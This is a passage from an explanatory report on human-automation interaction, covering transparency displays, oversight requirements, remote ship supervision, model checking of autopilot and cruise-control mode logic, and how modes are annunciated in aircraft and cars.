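Norman's fuel-leak incident shows the difference. A display of the autopilot's growing correction would have let the crew see into the autopilot, so they would have known that it was correcting more, but not why. A display of the growing weight difference between the wings would have let them see through the autopilot to the aircraft's problem, and might have helped them find the fuel leak sooner.

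*Ecological interface design*, which Chen and colleagues include among their display options, helps make a system transparent to operators. Designers represent abstract properties with visible features, such as the thickness of a line or the size of an icon. On a ship's chart, they might shade the areas where the ship has no room to manoeuvre, so that a navigator can judge the planned track at a glance.

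But a clear picture of the task can be wrong. If the ship fails to detect a fishing boat, a chart drawn from the ship's data will show open water. The operator needs to see into the system far enough to learn which sensors it used, and she needs another view of the sea to compare with the chart. Seeing through the system to the task is probably more useful for routine supervision, but when the ship behaves oddly she also needs to see into the system.

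### What recent lists contain and what they miss

Designers can compare their own lists with published ones. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into 21 types under six headings: information sharing, control and coordination, decision support, safety, performance monitoring, and capabilities and authority. In a test on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, 412 fitted one of the 21 types.

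Requirements to show the system's status were common in both collections. Those about what happens when things go wrong were much rarer, especially in the second.

| Type of requirement | First collection (361) | Second collection (448) |
|---|---|---|
| Showing system status | 35 | 40 |
| Announcing mode changes | 10 | 6 |
| Recovering from failure | 11 | 1 |
| Override and shutdown | 11 | 4 |
| Starting or restarting the system | 4 | 3 |
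| Saying when a problem is beyond a decision aid | 3 | 0 |

These counts do not measure importance. One well-written requirement for a stop button may be enough, whereas a factory needs many rules about the layout of the workspace. The researchers chose the second collection's sources to cover a range of fields, so the collection is not a representative sample. Still, it is striking that none of the 19 sources required a decision aid to tell the operator when it could not handle a problem. The aerospace sources among them also did not require systems to announce mode changes, despite decades of research on mode errors.

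Requirements for the system to monitor the human were also scarce, with nine in the first collection and 15 in the second. Mavridou and colleagues interviewed five experts, who all considered such monitoring essential but difficult. A machine can measure a person's physical performance much more easily than their understanding of the situation. This is a practical obstacle to Lyons' human state model. A system that takes control because it has wrongly classified the operator as tired creates a new surprise for her, so it should at least show her that classification.

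Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) give a shorter list of 14 heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging a design, in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They drew the heuristics from a review of 120 articles and revised them after two groups of practitioners, 21 people in total, had tried them out. According to the heuristics, operators should be told how the system works in general and why it made a particular decision. The system's modes should be clear, including the conditions that trigger a change, and operators should be able to predict its behaviour.

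They add that operators should be able to see which data the system has and which it lacks, including things that only people know. Operators should also be able to recognise when the system has misinterpreted its surroundings without detecting the error. For example, if mud covers a self-driving car's sensors, the car may detect obstacles on a clear road. An alarm that depends on the car recognising its own error will not sound, so the display has to show the car's interpretation beside evidence from the road.

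Jalaeian and colleagues also want operators to have enough time to intervene, which depends as much on staffing as on the display. They acknowledge that the heuristics still need empirical evaluation. The practitioners' feedback helped make the heuristics clearer and easier to apply, but it doesn't show that designs that follow them work better.

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) goes into far more detail, with 165 requirements in eight areas, including staff competence, well-being and whether the organisation is ready for the system. Its early trials on three prototypes suggest that design teams find the list acceptable, but they have not yet shown that it prevents accidents.

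### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU AI Act lists what providers of *high-risk* AI systems must tell deployers, the organisations that use these systems. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and safety components in electricity supply. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks, as well as the measures for human oversight. The system must also be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately.

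Article 14 concerns the people who do the overseeing. The provider must enable them to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
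- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act requires all this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", so designers must still work out what each operator needs. Article 14 covers the system's limitations and how to stop it better than many of the requirements that Mavridou and colleagues collected. It does not mention the system's plans or predicted outcomes, although people can hardly detect unexpected performance without knowing what to expect.

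These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

The Act leaves cars, aircraft and marine equipment largely to their own safety laws, which are supposed to take its requirements into account. The Act therefore applies to aviation less directly than *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests, and a ship's remote operator cannot simply rely on Article 14.

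### The ship example

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which sets the rules for autonomous ships, planned to adopt a non-mandatory code for them in May 2026. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises the draft, under which a ship must detect when it has left the conditions its designers planned for, enter a fallback state and notify the operator. The operator must be able to override the ship at any time, and the ship may not change the voyage plan without approval.

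The operator's main decision is whether to take over. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) lists three possible mistakes: taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over, and taking over at the wrong time. It also distinguishes cases in which the ship detects a hazard and proposes a solution, detects it but has no solution, or misses it. If the ship misses a hazard, it has nothing to explain, and only the operator can find the hazard.

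Van de Merwe and colleagues decide what to show first by working backwards through the ship's processing. Their minimum display shows the ship's decision, including its planned track for the next three six-minute steps, whether it intends to give way, and its current and next actions. A second layer adds the analysis, such as which vessels pose a risk and where the ship has room to manoeuvre. A third adds every detected object and the condition of the sensors.

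This order makes sense, because an operator who can see that the plan is sound does not need to inspect the sensors each time. However, a planned track alone doesn't show how close the ship will come to other traffic. Chen and colleagues argue for pairing an action with its outcome, so the predicted passing distance probably belongs in the minimum display too.

The following table combines these ideas. It is a starting point for discussion with operators, who may well disagree with parts of it.

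| Decision | Information needed | When | What can be left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this ship need my attention? | Mode, whether conditions are within its design limits, age of the latest data, important changes since the last check | Continuously, in brief | Individual sensor readings, distant traffic |
| Is its planned manoeuvre safe? | Planned track and speed, vessel it is avoiding, predicted passing distance and time, room to manoeuvre | Before it turns, and whenever the plan changes | Rejected plans, details of the calculation |
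| Has it missed or misread something? | Camera and radar pictures beside its own list of detected objects, sensor faults | At routine checks, and when it behaves oddly | How the detection software works |
| Should I take over? | Time left for a safe takeover, what the ship will do if she does nothing, quality of the control link | As soon as a problem appears | Full reasoning, earlier events |
| What should I do now that I have control? | Confirmation that she has control, heading, speed, rudder and thrust, nearby hazards, safe directions | From takeover until the danger has passed | The ship's abandoned plan |
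| Can it continue by itself? | Cause of the problem and whether it has gone, mode it will enter, its first action, the approved route | Before she returns control | Traffic the ship has already passed |

"Left out" means not shown on the main display at that moment. The operator should still be able to call up the details, and investigators will need them after an accident.

Operators can easily forget how old the data is, because a frozen picture of a calm sea looks much like a live one. Porathe suggests running a copy of the ship's control software on shore to bridge short breaks in communication. The display would then have to distinguish the copy's estimates from fresh reports, or the operator might trust an unconfirmed position.

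The time left for a takeover has to allow for a slow human response. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels which suggest that operators may need more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. For merchant ships, survey results suggest that operators need minutes.

The first row of the table matters more when one operator supervises several ships. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet waters, spending about ten minutes on each every hour. The operator would be away from each ship for about 50 minutes at a time and would need a short record of what had changed. Christensen and colleagues cite a study in which operators performed worse with three ships than with one, so a better display may not be enough to make six manageable.

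Suppose one of her ships meets another vessel head-on and plans a 12-degree turn to starboard. The predicted passing distance looks safe, so she has no need to study how the ship chose the turn. But the camera shows a small boat close to the new track, flying a flag that warns of divers in the water. The ship has detected the boat and plans to pass it at a distance that would be acceptable if nobody were in the water. Christensen and colleagues point out that conventional collision avoidance software does not interpret such flags.

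The ship's software had not taken the divers into account, so a fuller explanation of its plan would not have revealed them. The operator sees that she has four minutes to take over safely. She takes control, confirms that the ship is responding, and slows down while she finds a wider way around the boat. Before returning control, she checks that the ship will rejoin its approved route without turning back towards the divers.

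## Checking the mode logic for surprises

Once designers have written down the system's modes and everything that makes it change mode, they can also search these rules for surprises before anyone draws a display.

They usually write the rules as a *finite state machine*. It has the states the system can be in, the events that can happen, and the transitions, which specify the next state for each event in each state. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, give the example of a light with two switches that is on when exactly one switch is up. It has four states, one for each combination of switch positions, and two events, one for flipping each switch.

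### Comparing the system with the mental model

Analysts can write an operator's mental model as a state machine too. Suppose a guest believes that the light is on whenever the switch she last touched is up. Both switches start down, and the light is off. She flips the first switch up and the light comes on, as she expects. Then she flips the second one up and the light goes off, so her model no longer matches the real system.

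Anyone can find that sequence by hand. For larger systems, analysts use a *model checker*, a program that starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, and repeats this from each new state until no new states appear. It tests each state against a condition the analyst has written, such as "the guest's expectation matches the light". If the condition fails, the program prints the sequence of events that led to that state, called a counterexample.

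Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied this technique to autopilots. He acknowledged that a test pilot in a simulator behaves more like an airline pilot than any state machine does. But test pilots can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while a model checker can run a crude imitation of the pilot through all of them. Experience with computer hardware suggested to him that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more faults than a partial search of the real system. He still wanted designers to run experiments with people.

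### Rushby's altitude-capture example

Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after abandoning a landing and was cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled in 5,000 feet. This armed *altitude capture*, which makes the aircraft level off at the chosen altitude. He set a climb rate of about 2,000 feet a minute.

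At 4,000 feet he switched the autopilot from holding a climb rate to holding an airspeed. Three seconds later, as the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot entered a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and this disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed how quickly they reached 5,000 feet. Now it cancelled the levelling mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing was set to stop the climb at 5,000 feet. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as they flew through the altitude. Capture had armed, but he had unknowingly cancelled the levelling mode that replaced it. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

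Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: its pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling or altitude hold) and whether capture was armed. He left out the actual altitude and speed. The pilot's mental model has one variable, whether the aircraft will level off.

| Event | What the autopilot does | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold | Changes to that mode | No change |
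| Pilot presses the capture button | Arms capture, or disarms it if it was armed | Capture goes on or off |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, enters levelling mode and disarms capture | No change |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If levelling or armed, changes to altitude hold and disarms capture | Capture is complete |

The two machines agree if the pilot expects the aircraft to level off exactly when capture is armed or the autopilot is in levelling mode. Rushby's program took 0.24 seconds to find a sequence that breaks this condition:

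| Event | Pitch mode | Capture | Will it level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | Not armed | No | No |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling | Not armed | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | Not armed | **No** | **Yes** |

This is what happened to the captain, without the change to airspeed mode, which turns out to be irrelevant.

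Leveson and Palmer had already found the same problem when they examined a specification by hand. They suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft is holding the chosen altitude, so that it still levels off at 5,000 feet if the pilot changes the climb rate at the last moment. Rushby made this change, ran the program again and found a new surprise: if the pilot selects altitude hold partway up, the repaired autopilot disarms capture, but the pilot still expects it to work when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer had not reported this, although they had warned that their repair might interfere with other behaviour.

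Rushby then changed the rules so that altitude hold only suspends capture. The third run showed that if a pilot presses the capture button again during levelling, intending to cancel, capture is disarmed but the aircraft still levels off. He made the autopilot ignore the button in levelling mode. The fourth run covered all seven states the system could reach and showed no disagreement.

That clean result generously assumes that the pilot knows the button does nothing during levelling. In Rushby's final rules, pressing the ignored button does not change the pilot's expectation either. But Rushby's initial mental model did not include levelling mode at all, and a pilot who still held that model would press the button and believe that she had cancelled the capture. Rushby says that the best solution is not obvious, and that he does not know whether his rules match the real autopilot.

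He also used the method to test a display. He added a light that is on whenever capture is armed, and a pilot who sometimes misremembers whether she armed it. If she checks the light before every action, her expectation is correct after every action. Real pilots check less diligently, and all three in the Asiana cockpit missed the change to HOLD.

### Degani's cruise control

The MD-88 captain misunderstood his autopilot, but operators can also be surprised by a system they understand perfectly. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, analyse an incident that happened to Degani. One rainy night, in slow traffic, he set his cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. His exit ramp ran downhill and then up to a curve at a busy intersection, so he lifted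 his foot to slow down. The cruise control took over again when the car's speed fell just below 40. The jolt surprised him, and he lost control as the car sped into the intersection, which was luckily empty.

They describe five states of the car and driver:

| Cruise control | Who controls the speed | If the driver's foot is off the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
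| On, no speed set | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
| On, speed set, but driver has braked | Driver | Car keeps slowing |
| Engaged, driver overriding with the accelerator | Driver | Car slows to the set speed, then holds it |
| Engaged and active | Cruise control | Car holds the set speed |

The car had no indicator to show that the cruise control was engaged, and its switches were in the same position in the second and fourth states. A driver who knew every rule in the table could not tell what would happen when he lifted his foot unless he remembered what he had done earlier. Andre and Degani exclude memory from their analysis because they think the display should make remembering unnecessary. Barshi and colleagues found the same kind of ambiguity in the 737 MAX's trim system.

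This leads to a practical test. **If two internal states look identical on the display but respond differently to the same input in a way that matters to the operator, the display is inadequate.**

To apply the test, designers group together all the states that look, sound and feel the same to the operator, including the positions of switches. They then try each event on every pair of states within a group. They need to look only one step ahead, because if a pair leads to two other states that look alike but later behave differently, the test will catch those when it reaches them. Designers then judge whether each difference matters for the operator's task. A driver can ignore a change in how the car calculates the throttle setting, but not a car that accelerates towards a junction.

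The test also helps designers choose the indicator. A lamp marked "cruise on" would be lit in four of the five states, so it would not have helped Degani. A display of the set speed would look the same whether he had braked or was overriding the system, although the car would return to that speed by itself only in the second case. He needed an indicator for "engaged". In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, Heymann and Degani propose a formal procedure for generating the interface and the user manual.

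A display can pass the test and still be inadequate for its operator. The MD-88's panel showed the pitch mode in one window and whether capture was armed in another, which is enough to distinguish every state in Rushby's model. But the captain got this information as a change of label and a blank window while he was reaching for the wheel.

### Checking an industry standard

Rushby's and Degani's examples are small enough to follow by hand. In *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, Byrnes and Sturton checked ISO 15622:2018, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. The standard describes modes such as standby, speed control, following the car ahead, and hold, in which the car has stopped behind another.

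The researchers wrote four conditions that a predictable system should meet. First, the car should not change mode without input from the driver. Second, the same mode, inputs and internal variables should always lead to the same next mode. Third, this should still hold when the only internal variables considered are those the driver can see. The third condition closely resembles the display test, except that it assumes the driver knows the current mode. Fourth, a command from the driver should have the same effect in a given mode whatever the surroundings. To check the last three, the researchers ran two copies of the system side by side and searched for cases where the copies should have ended up in the same mode but did not.

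The analysis found 116 violations. For instance, the standard allows a car to leave hold and start driving again automatically, but does not specify when, or which mode the car should enter.

They then simulated eight traffic scenarios with a driver who acts on the wrong mode and corrects the mistake after a delay. For example, if the car ahead brakes while the system is on standby, a driver who thinks her car is following it does nothing. The researchers called a violation dangerous if the confused driver crashed from at least one starting position where an unconfused driver would not. By this measure, 62 of the 116 violations were potentially dangerous.

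The figure of 116 is not a count of faults in cars on the road, because a manufacturer can settle an ambiguity that the standard leaves open, and one ambiguity can violate several conditions. Adaptive cruise control is also supposed to change mode without the driver, since it has to slow down when it catches up with a lorry. The count of 62 is more useful, because designers can use it to decide which cases to examine first.

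### Simpler logic, a better display or more training

Designers can respond to a surprise by changing the logic, adding an indication or training the operator. Changing the logic is usually best if done early enough, because it does not depend on anyone's attention or memory. If capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches 5,000 feet, the captain's late turn of the wheel is harmless even if he never learns why. But each change can introduce new surprises, as Rushby's did, so designers have to repeat the check.

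Mauro and colleagues doubt that designers can make aircraft automation much simpler, because it has to deal with a complex environment. That may be true of the system as a whole, but the repair to altitude capture removed no function that pilots needed.

When the display hides a state, as in Degani's car, the natural remedy is to add an indication. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend keeping the current mode visible at all times. An indication would have helped less on the MD-88, because the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed, too soon for anyone to have read a label. A display could only have warned him afterwards, in the roughly 15 seconds before the aircraft passed 5,000 feet.

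Training is the weakest remedy for rare events. In one case from Mauro and colleagues' survey of airline pilots, air traffic control assigns a new, lower altitude just as the autopilot begins to level off, a phase called altitude capture. The pilot dials in the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing. Of 89 pilots, 44 gave only acceptable explanations for this and 37 gave no acceptable explanation. Neither flying experience nor the source of their automation training predicted how well pilots did across the cases.

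Better training may still help. Mauro and colleagues suggest teaching, for each mode, what it controls, what data it uses, what target it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses the target. However, even if Degani had known all the rules, he would not have known which state his car was in. Training could only have given him a habit, such as switching off the cruise control before every exit, and he would have had to remember that too.

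### What the models leave out

A model checker compares the system with the mental model the analyst supplies. If real operators believe something else, finding no mismatches is weak evidence that the system won't surprise them. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes a proposal to build mental models from questionnaires and refine them step by step, but concludes that extracting an accurate model from an operator remains difficult.

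Analysts are looking for designs that violate plausible expectations, so Rushby does not think they need an accurate model of any particular person. They can take the expectations from training materials or human factors experts. The misconceptions that researchers have found in surveys and simulators are another good source. For example, an analyst could write down the Asiana captain's belief that the autothrottle would resume controlling the speed, and search for every sequence in which that belief is wrong. Rushby also suggests checking the mental model from one aircraft against the logic of another, to find out what pilots must relearn when they switch.

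The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Rushby wrote that programs routinely examined tens of millions of states, and often far more with symbolic methods, but Bolton and colleagues consider this growth one of the main obstacles. Continuous quantities such as speed and altitude are even harder to handle, and in 2013 the available techniques could manage about six of them at most.

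Analysts therefore simplify, as Rushby did when he replaced the altitude with "near" and "reached". His model includes the captain's mistake but not the tenth of a second, which matters a lot when choosing a remedy. It also leaves out operators who are overloaded or who know the right rule but fail to recall it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the exhaustive search with a simulation that includes time.

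### Systems that learn

A learned system poses a more basic problem, because analysts have no complete list of modes to check. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), complete verification of realistic systems with learned components is still not feasible.

Engineers can still check the ordinary software around the learned part. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a common arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system, a simpler fallback controller keeps it safe, and a decision module switches between them. *GURU* (2026) applies the same arrangement to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a rules engine making the switch.

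The decision module has few states, so designers can check it much as Rushby checked the autopilot. Suppose the cargo ship switches to its fallback controller and slows down. Once the decision module determines that the situation is safe and stable, it can switch back by itself, and the ship speeds up without a command, much like Degani's car. If the display reads "automatic" under both controllers, the display fails the test. Designers can also search for any sequence of takeovers and lost connections that leaves nobody steering the ship, or leaves the operator and the software both trying to steer it.

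Software agents have a similar layer in the program that decides which actions they may take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys methods that treat the agent's task, memory and past tool calls as a state, and each action as a transition. The model checker can treat the language model as a source of unpredictable choices and check whether any available choice leads to something forbidden, such as exposing personal data, without having to predict which action the agent will choose.

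*FAVA* (2026) uses a language model only to translate the user's instructions into structured permissions, and a separate solver determines whether an action is allowed. The solver enforces the permissions exactly, even if they are wrong because the language model mistranslated the instructions.

*SoK* (2025) proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent will always stay within a fixed set of permissions. A program that blocks forbidden actions avoids this problem because it does not have to predict what the agent will try.

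The permission layer can also surprise the user while working as its designers intended. Suppose a user allows an agent to change files for one task. She assumes the permission ends with the task, but the software keeps it until she closes the session. Her mental model matches the software only until the task ends. She may not notice the mismatch until she asks a question about another folder and the agent edits the files there without requesting permission.

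## Showing the current mode and announcing changes

An operator can be confused even when the display distinguishes every state of the system, because she may be looking elsewhere when the mode changes or may not know what the new label means. Designers therefore have to decide what to show all the time, how to mark a change, whether to show the mode's name or its effect, and whether to use a sense other than sight.

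### The flight mode annunciator

Airliners show their modes on the *flight mode annunciator*, a narrow strip that usually runs along the top of each pilot's main flight display. On a Boeing 777 it has separate columns for the autothrottle, for steering left and right, and for climbing and descending. The active mode appears in green. Any armed mode, which will take over when its conditions are met, appears below it in smaller white letters. When a mode becomes active, a green box surrounds its name for ten seconds.

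The US certification rule for autopilots and autothrottles on large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1329, covers most of the choices behind this design. Manufacturers must indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and transitions and reversions, in which the system switches to another mode by itself. They must group the indications logically and make them visible to each pilot in all expected lighting.

Under the rule, the position of a selector switch does not count as an indication of the mode. The switch shows what the pilot selected, but the system may since have done something else, as when the 737-300 stopped following a selected climb rate.

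The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the rule recommends an extra visual cue, such as a box or flashing text, for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active. It reserves sounds for special cases. That is sensible, because modes change many times on a normal flight and pilots would soon ignore a tone that sounded at every change.

The rule requires stronger alerts when a system switches off than when it changes mode. It requires a visual and an audible warning when the autopilot disengages, and a caution when the autothrottle does. Neither alert would have helped the Asiana crew at San Francisco, because their autothrottle was still switched on in HOLD mode. Their only notice of the change to HOLD was a new word on the annunciator.

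### What pilots look at

A box that lasts ten seconds helps only if somebody looks at it in that time. In an experiment published in 2007, Sarter and two colleagues had twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots fly a one-hour scenario in a full simulator, with several events designed to challenge their grasp of the automation. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their actions, and tested their understanding of the system.

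The pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than the mode indications. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed mode changes the automation made by itself. Sometimes they looked at the annunciator but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

Pilots can reasonably watch speed and altitude most, since those show whether the aircraft is safe now. But a wrong mode may take a minute or more to affect either one. The Asiana aircraft was still at the correct speed at 500 feet, although it was in the wrong mode.

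*Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* cites the 2007 experiment as evidence that looking at an indication does not guarantee awareness or understanding. It adds that operators can be aware of something they have not looked at directly. For example, a pilot might hear a colleague call out the new mode. Eye-tracking can therefore show that operators do not read a display, but researchers need other evidence, such as the pilot's control inputs, to show that anybody understood it.

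A pilot who never looks at the annunciator needs a signal that attracts attention. If the pilot looks but misunderstands the label, the label itself needs to be improved, because a brighter box around it will not make it clearer.

### Naming the mode or showing its effect

In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (2021), Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues reviewed how designers in these three fields display a system's mode. They searched for papers published since 2011, found 1,051, and kept 103 that described a mode display or discussed how to improve one. Of these, 45 were about aircraft, 42 about cars and 16 about robots.

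They describe word labels as the most common way to show a mode, followed by icons, but they counted icons in more of the car papers (12, against nine for words). The words vary widely, with car interfaces using terms such as "assist", "auto" and "manual", and robot interfaces using "supervised", "inspection" or "autonomous mode". A driver who reads "assist" also needs to know whether the car is steering.

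Aviation labels are more consistent but harder to interpret. Sebok and Wickens, quoted in the review, describe the typical indication as a three- or four-letter code that pilots have to translate from memory into what the aircraft will do. According to another reviewed paper, the number of modes on modern aircraft has risen to about 20, but the way they are displayed has hardly changed since autopilots could only hold an altitude or a heading.

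The same code can also have opposite effects. Flight level change makes the aircraft climb or descend depending on the selected altitude. A label reading "climb to 3,000" would have shown the Asiana pilot that he was not going to descend.

Mode names still have advantages because they are short, they match the manuals, and pilots can call them out to each other. A description of the mode's effect takes up more room, and it may be wrong if the computer has to predict the effect. Designers can often combine the two by showing the mode's name with its target and the direction it is moving the aircraft.

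That combination puts more information on the display. The review counted 23 papers that described existing mode displays as insufficient and 11 that raised the risk of overload. Much of the aviation work therefore makes small changes, such as simplifying existing pages or moving the mode indications. One proposal puts them on the mode control panel, where pilots select modes. This should make it easier for pilots to check their own selections, but it probably does little to help them notice changes they did not command, because they have no reason to look at the panel then.

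Jalaeian and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for deciding what stays on the screen. Icons and numbers that appear under particular conditions are enough when a situation is simple and predictable, but operators need continuous displays of relationships and change over time when it is complex and uncertain. By this rule, a cargo ship's mode could be shown as a single word, while its distance from other traffic needs a continuous picture. The word should stay visible too, so that the operator does not have to remember the mode.

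### Touch, sound and the edge of vision

Pilots already use their eyes for almost everything else, so researchers have tried announcing mode changes through other senses. In a cockpit simulator, Sklar and Sarter (1999) compared a visual indication, a vibration on the skin, and both together. The automation changed mode without a command while the pilots were busy with visual tasks. Pilots detected more of the changes and responded faster when the signal included vibration than when it was only visual. The vibration did not make them worse at their other tasks.

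Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tested two displays that signalled a mode change in the pilot's peripheral vision, where people are good at noticing change even when they cannot read. Both led to more detections and faster responses than the standard indication, and neither interfered more with other visual tasks.

These results are good evidence that the usual annunciator attracts attention poorly. They are weaker evidence about daily use, because a pilot in an experiment feels the signal for a few hours at most, whereas an airline pilot would feel it on every flight, usually for changes that were expected and harmless.

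The costs that Dönmez Özkan and colleagues collected are mostly of this kind:

| Signal | Reported problem |
|---|---|
| Sound | Less effective in a noisy cockpit; pilots rejected it as the main way of receiving information |
| Vibration | Effective, but too imprecise and soon frustrating |
| Vibration in the steering wheel | Made drivers' responses worse |
| More noticeable visual cues | Can confuse or overload pilots who already have several screens |

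A vibration signals that something has changed but not what. Designers can give different changes different patterns, but operators then have another code to memorise. It seems better to use one vibration to make the operator look at the display, and to show there what has changed.

Operators also have to be able to pick out the signal from everything else in the cockpit or control room. Jalaeian and colleagues warn that signals can mask one another, and recommend spreading them across the senses and giving each important signal a unique quality. For example, if a seat already vibrates for lane departures, a similar vibration is a poor way to announce mode changes.

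*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that touch has no drawbacks. In the experiment, 18 people supervised a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on theirs almost simultaneously. The participants then reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order.

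Participants did this with four camera views, with a vibrating vest while the screens were off, and with both. A one-second vibration on the vest showed the direction of each approaching vehicle. In the drone scenario, vibrations on the chest or abdomen also showed whether the vehicle was coming from above or below. After each trial, participants rated their situation awareness and workload.

| Average rating | Cameras only | Vest only | Both |
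|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Awareness, drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Workload, car | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Workload, drone | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Across the two scenarios, awareness was significantly higher with the vest, with or without the cameras, than with the cameras alone. Workload did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

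The second conclusion goes too far because it relies on participants' ratings of their own awareness. The paper cites earlier work in which ratings from this questionnaire were more closely associated with people's confidence than with what they knew. The researchers could have checked the participants' verbal reports against what actually happened, and the computer recorded when participants were ready to answer, but the paper gives no results for accuracy or speed. People who could see nothing rated their awareness higher than people watching four cameras did, but may well have felt more certain because the vest gave them the answer.

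The vest marked every hazard, while people in the camera condition had to find the hazards themselves, so arrows on the screen might have helped just as much. With 18 participants, all postgraduate students or research staff at one university, the study could also easily have missed a modest increase in workload.

While preparing the experiment, the researchers switched from vibrations that swept across the body to simple pulses at fixed points, because the sweeping vibrations worked for a single hazard but confused people when there were several. This fits with using touch for very simple messages. The experiment did not test mode changes, and its trials lasted seconds, so it does not show whether a vest would help somebody supervising a quiet system for hours.

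### Which functions are on in a car

Drivers have less help than pilots with mode indicators. Pilots train on a particular aircraft and usually have a colleague beside them who may notice a wrong mode. A driver may have just bought or borrowed the car and not yet know what its indicators mean.

Tesla's controls can leave a driver mistaken about which mode the car is in. According to Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, pressing the right scroll button on the steering wheel once starts cruise control. If the owner has chosen the "Single Click" setting, the same press also starts Autosteer, which steers the car within its lane. Someone used to "Single Click" who drives a car without it can press the button once and expect the car to steer when it will not. A chime sounds when cruise control starts, but the driver cannot tell from it whether the car is also steering.

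The pedals also provide little feedback. Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* explains that the accelerator pedal does not move when the Model 3 speeds up by itself. Drivers therefore cannot feel the change through the pedal, which is often how they first notice what the car is doing.

In another version of Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, the touchscreen shows the cruising speed in grey when cruise control is available but off. The driver has to notice the colour, because the number alone does not show whether the car is holding that speed or would hold it only if cruise control were turned on.

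There is evidence that such details confuse real drivers, but little of it comes from long experience on the road. Among the 103 papers, Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found only one long-term study in ordinary use, in which Endsley recorded her own experiences with a Tesla Model S over six months. She reported mode confusion, unexpected interactions between modes, and problems with training and distraction. Her confusion is more striking because, as a human factors researcher, she was better prepared than most owners, but a single driver's experience cannot show how common such confusion is.

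Most of the other evidence comes from simulators, with a few driving tests. In one driving test, a sound combined with a symbol in the instrument cluster was not enough to communicate the mode efficiently. A simulator study found that drivers' mode awareness depended on what else they were doing while the car drove itself. This is a problem for designers because they cannot control what drivers do in their own cars, which may differ from the activity used to test an indicator.

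Some researchers in the review suggest giving cars fewer modes. That would help more than adding another symbol, because a driver cannot confuse two functions that always switch on and off together. Prediction might also help, according to the review. If software could anticipate and resolve conflicts between what the driver and the car are about to do, the display would have fewer cases to cover. But the software would have to infer the driver's beliefs from her behaviour, and Dönmez Özkan and colleagues doubt that this could fully replace mode indicators.

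### Overriding a system without switching it off

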